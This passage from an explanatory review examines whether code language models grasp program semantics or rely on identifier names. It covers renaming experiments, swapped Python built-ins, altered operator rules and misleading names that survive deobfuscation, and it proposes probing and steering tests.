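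Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested the empirical claim by renaming everything in a program while keeping its behaviour the same. They used the benchmarks ClassEval, which contains Python classes with descriptive names such as `MinesweeperGame`, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming contests, where the typical variable name has two letters.

Their first task was to summarise the code. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, on a scale that runs up to 100:

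| Model | ClassEval classes, original / renamed | LiveCodeBench functions, original / renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 / 58.7 | 73.4 / 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 / 72.1 | 87.7 / 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 / 76.7 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 / 66.4 | 77.5 / 78.2 |

GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper class when the code had its original names, but described updates to a grid line by line when the names were removed. This is weak evidence that the model lacks semantics, because the line-by-line description could be accurate. Names indicate what a program is for, so removing them removes some of that information. A summary that describes the behaviour correctly but misses the purpose will match the reference summary poorly.

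Predicting a program's output is a better test, since names have no effect on the answer. Le and colleagues selected 37 complex ClassEval samples and 96 complex LiveCodeBench solutions, and renamed them in four ways. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged here over the same four models:

| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1 | 90.4 |
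| Neutral | `var1`, `var2` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Hard to tell apart | long strings of near-identical characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| From an unrelated field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowers the average, so names do affect these models' predictions. But if the models took a program's behaviour from its names, misleading names should do the most damage. On LiveCodeBench they did the least on average, and in all four models they did less than names that are hard to tell apart. Much of the loss may therefore come from the difficulty of keeping similar names separate, which is a problem with tracking variables rather than a sign that names supply the meaning. (On ClassEval, a single sample is worth 2.7 points, so small differences there mean little.)

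A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. Le and colleagues gave the models new inputs and counted how often they answered with the benchmark's old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names that are hard to tell apart and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never did it. Familiar names apparently help some models retrieve a memorised answer.

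Names can also change how a model reaches a correct answer. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a Java method called `binomialCoefficient`. Given that name, a model recognised the formula and used it to get the output, 3. After the researchers renamed everything and added useless code, the model worked through the program line by line and again got 3. Its usual reliance on the name didn't mean it couldn't follow the code.

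### How do newer models do?

Several studies from 2026 tested newer models, with mixed results. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions whose output the model has to predict. They tried new inputs, variable names taken from unrelated projects, and restructured code, for example with a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

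| Model | Original | New inputs | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 99 | 98 | 96 |

Gemini 3 Pro barely depends on the names or the exact form of these programs. It was also correct on every input for 97% of the functions.

Names can't be the main reason GPT-5.2's accuracy fell, even though its results look like a clear case of reliance on surface cues. Its accuracy fell almost as much when only the input changed and the code stayed the same. It may have memorised answers from CRUXEval, which was published in 2024. Another possible explanation is that it did little reasoning before answering because Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all the commercial models. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano lost only 0.2 points on new inputs.

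GPT-5.2's errors were also concentrated in certain functions. It was right on every new input for 56% of the functions. If its errors had been spread at random, 80% accuracy on ten inputs per function would have given it a perfect score on only about 10% of them. So it seems to have had a reliable way of handling many of the functions but trouble with certain others.

All three models did worse when the input made the program crash. GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 15%. But Spiess and colleagues suggest that the models may have made up a plausible output value because they were prompted for one.

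Other recent results also suggest that capable models depend less on names:

- In *CTE-Bench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had to predict how software services would respond to operations. Renaming the identifiers lowered its accuracy from about 64% to 61%. Its predictions for the original and renamed versions agreed with each other as often as two runs on the renamed version did.
- Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, had models translate deliberately obscured programs into Python. GPT-4.1's success rate went from 93% to 90%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 88% to 91%. Some weaker models lost more, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which fell from 72% to 60%.

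The translation result is weaker evidence about meaning than the other result. A model can translate a program line by line without working out what the program does, and Bender and Koller acknowledge that accurate translation may not require understanding. The programs also came from HumanEval, a well-known benchmark whose solutions the models had probably seen.

Misleading names still have some effect. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* reports that they lowered performance more than anonymous names did across the models and four tasks it tested. But on the Python variables whose types follow from the surrounding code, the effects were smaller and varied in direction. This fits the idea that models use names most when the code doesn't determine the answer, which is often sensible. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds that reasoning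 models make more high-confidence errors when names are misleading.

GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so even these results describe models at least about a year old. The results don't support a general claim that current models fail when names change.

### Familiar names with new meanings

Renaming gives a model unfamiliar names for the same program. A harder test keeps a familiar name and changes what it does, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did when they swapped Python's built-ins. In one of their examples, the model has to complete a function that prints the length of `x`:

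```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Here `print` measures length, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`, but the models preferred `print(len(x))`. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models tended to prefer the wrong version more strongly.

A model could understand the swap and still prefer the usual text, because these models had learned to predict what people write, and people almost always write `print(len(x))`. The researchers therefore also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right one less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models 10–18% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the chat models still favored the familiar version when asked explicitly about correctness.

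That was in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 frontier models a program and the rules of the small C-like language it was written in, then asked for the final values of its variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with changed rules and more complex programs.

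This headline figure combines two difficulties, so it doesn't show how much the exchanged operators alone matter. As a control, the study also tests rules that replace the operators and keywords with symbols from a rare ancient script, for which a model has no learned programming meanings to override. A model that fails only on the exchanged operators is probably being misled by their usual meanings, whereas one that does just as badly with the rare symbols has trouble applying written rules in general.

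The rare symbols make programs take up more tokens, raising the median for the shortest set from 81 to 142. Thimmaiah and colleagues examined this problem separately, and *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) avoids it with new symbols that are each a single token.

### Correct comments beside wrong names

A model may also have the right information about a program and still keep a misleading name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) took a JavaScript program that simulated objects pushing each other apart and changed the name `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`. Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program with a tool and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore readable code.

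Opus kept wrong names in its code in all eight baseline runs. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with wrong names, its comments or explanations described the real operation. For example, it wrote "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`. Opus kept both wrong names, `attraction` and `amplification`, in all 12 runs with four versions of the prompt, even though three versions asked it to check each name against the mathematics or warned about false names. But when the prompt asked for a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none. Results were similar for a second program, which finds the shortest path.

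This suggests that a model can have semantic information available and still default to copying names. Copying may also have been reasonable, because the task was to recover the original source and `attraction` was the name in that source. Opus corrected misleading names when the code was readable from the start, so it doesn't copy them in every setting. The evidence is limited to two programs and mostly one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo was the only person who scored the comments and knew which names were false.

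The outputs don't show what the model represented when it wrote the name. If a comment comes after the name, the model may have computed the direction of the force only while writing the comment. Researchers could test this by training a probe to distinguish forces that attract from forces that repel, then applying it to the hidden state just before the model writes `attraction`. If the probe detected repulsion, the hidden state would have contained the right information even though the model wrote the wrong name. This test would require access to Opus's hidden states, or an open model that behaves the same way.

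### Is the representation absent or overridden?

Behaviour can't settle whether a model stores syntax and semantics separately, because a model could predict every output correctly even if both shared the same neurons and directions. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes "n is now 4" can read the value back from its own text, so a correct answer doesn't show that any one hidden state held all the values at once. Written explanations aren't a reliable guide either. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites work by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which models sometimes gave flawed explanations for correct predictions.

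Failures are also ambiguous. A model that writes `print(len(x))` may not represent the swap, or it may represent the swap but be more strongly influenced by the familiar phrase. Rai and colleagues found a similar conflict in models that closed brackets incorrectly, where unreliable components outweighed reliable ones.

Rong and colleagues' main experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Obscuring Java programs made four small models 6 to 12 points less accurate at judging whether statements about the programs' behaviour were true. The researchers then used program analysis to find the code that affects the result, and increased the models' attention to it. This restored much of the lost accuracy without further training, so the models could use the relevant code once directed to it. But the analysis supplied part of the semantics from outside, and the models may not have represented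 which lines mattered.

An experiment with swapped built-ins could tell the two explanations apart. It would need an open model that still makes the mistake, and three versions of each program:

| Lines before the function | What `len` does |
|---|---|
| `len, print = len, print` | measures length |
| `len, print = print, len` | prints |
| `len, print = print, len`, written twice | measures length |

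The first two versions contain the same tokens, and the third contains swaps that cancel out. Researchers would train a probe on the hidden state just before the function body to predict whether the names have their usual meanings. They would train it on some pairs of built-ins and test it on others, such as `min` and `max`, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising names. A probe that only detects swap statements would fail on the third version.

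Researchers could then steer the model, as Lucchetti and Guha did for types. They would compute the steering vector from programs where the model handles reassigned names correctly and similar programs where it doesn't, again using other built-ins. If adding this vector made the model write `len(print(x))`, and adding a random vector didn't, the model must have got the information about the swap from the program. Together with a successful probe, this would be good evidence that the familiar phrase had overridden a representation of the swap.

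If the probe succeeded but steering didn't help, the information would be present, but there would be no evidence that the model could use it. If linear and nonlinear probes both failed at every layer and token position tested, the model most likely hadn't represented the swap.
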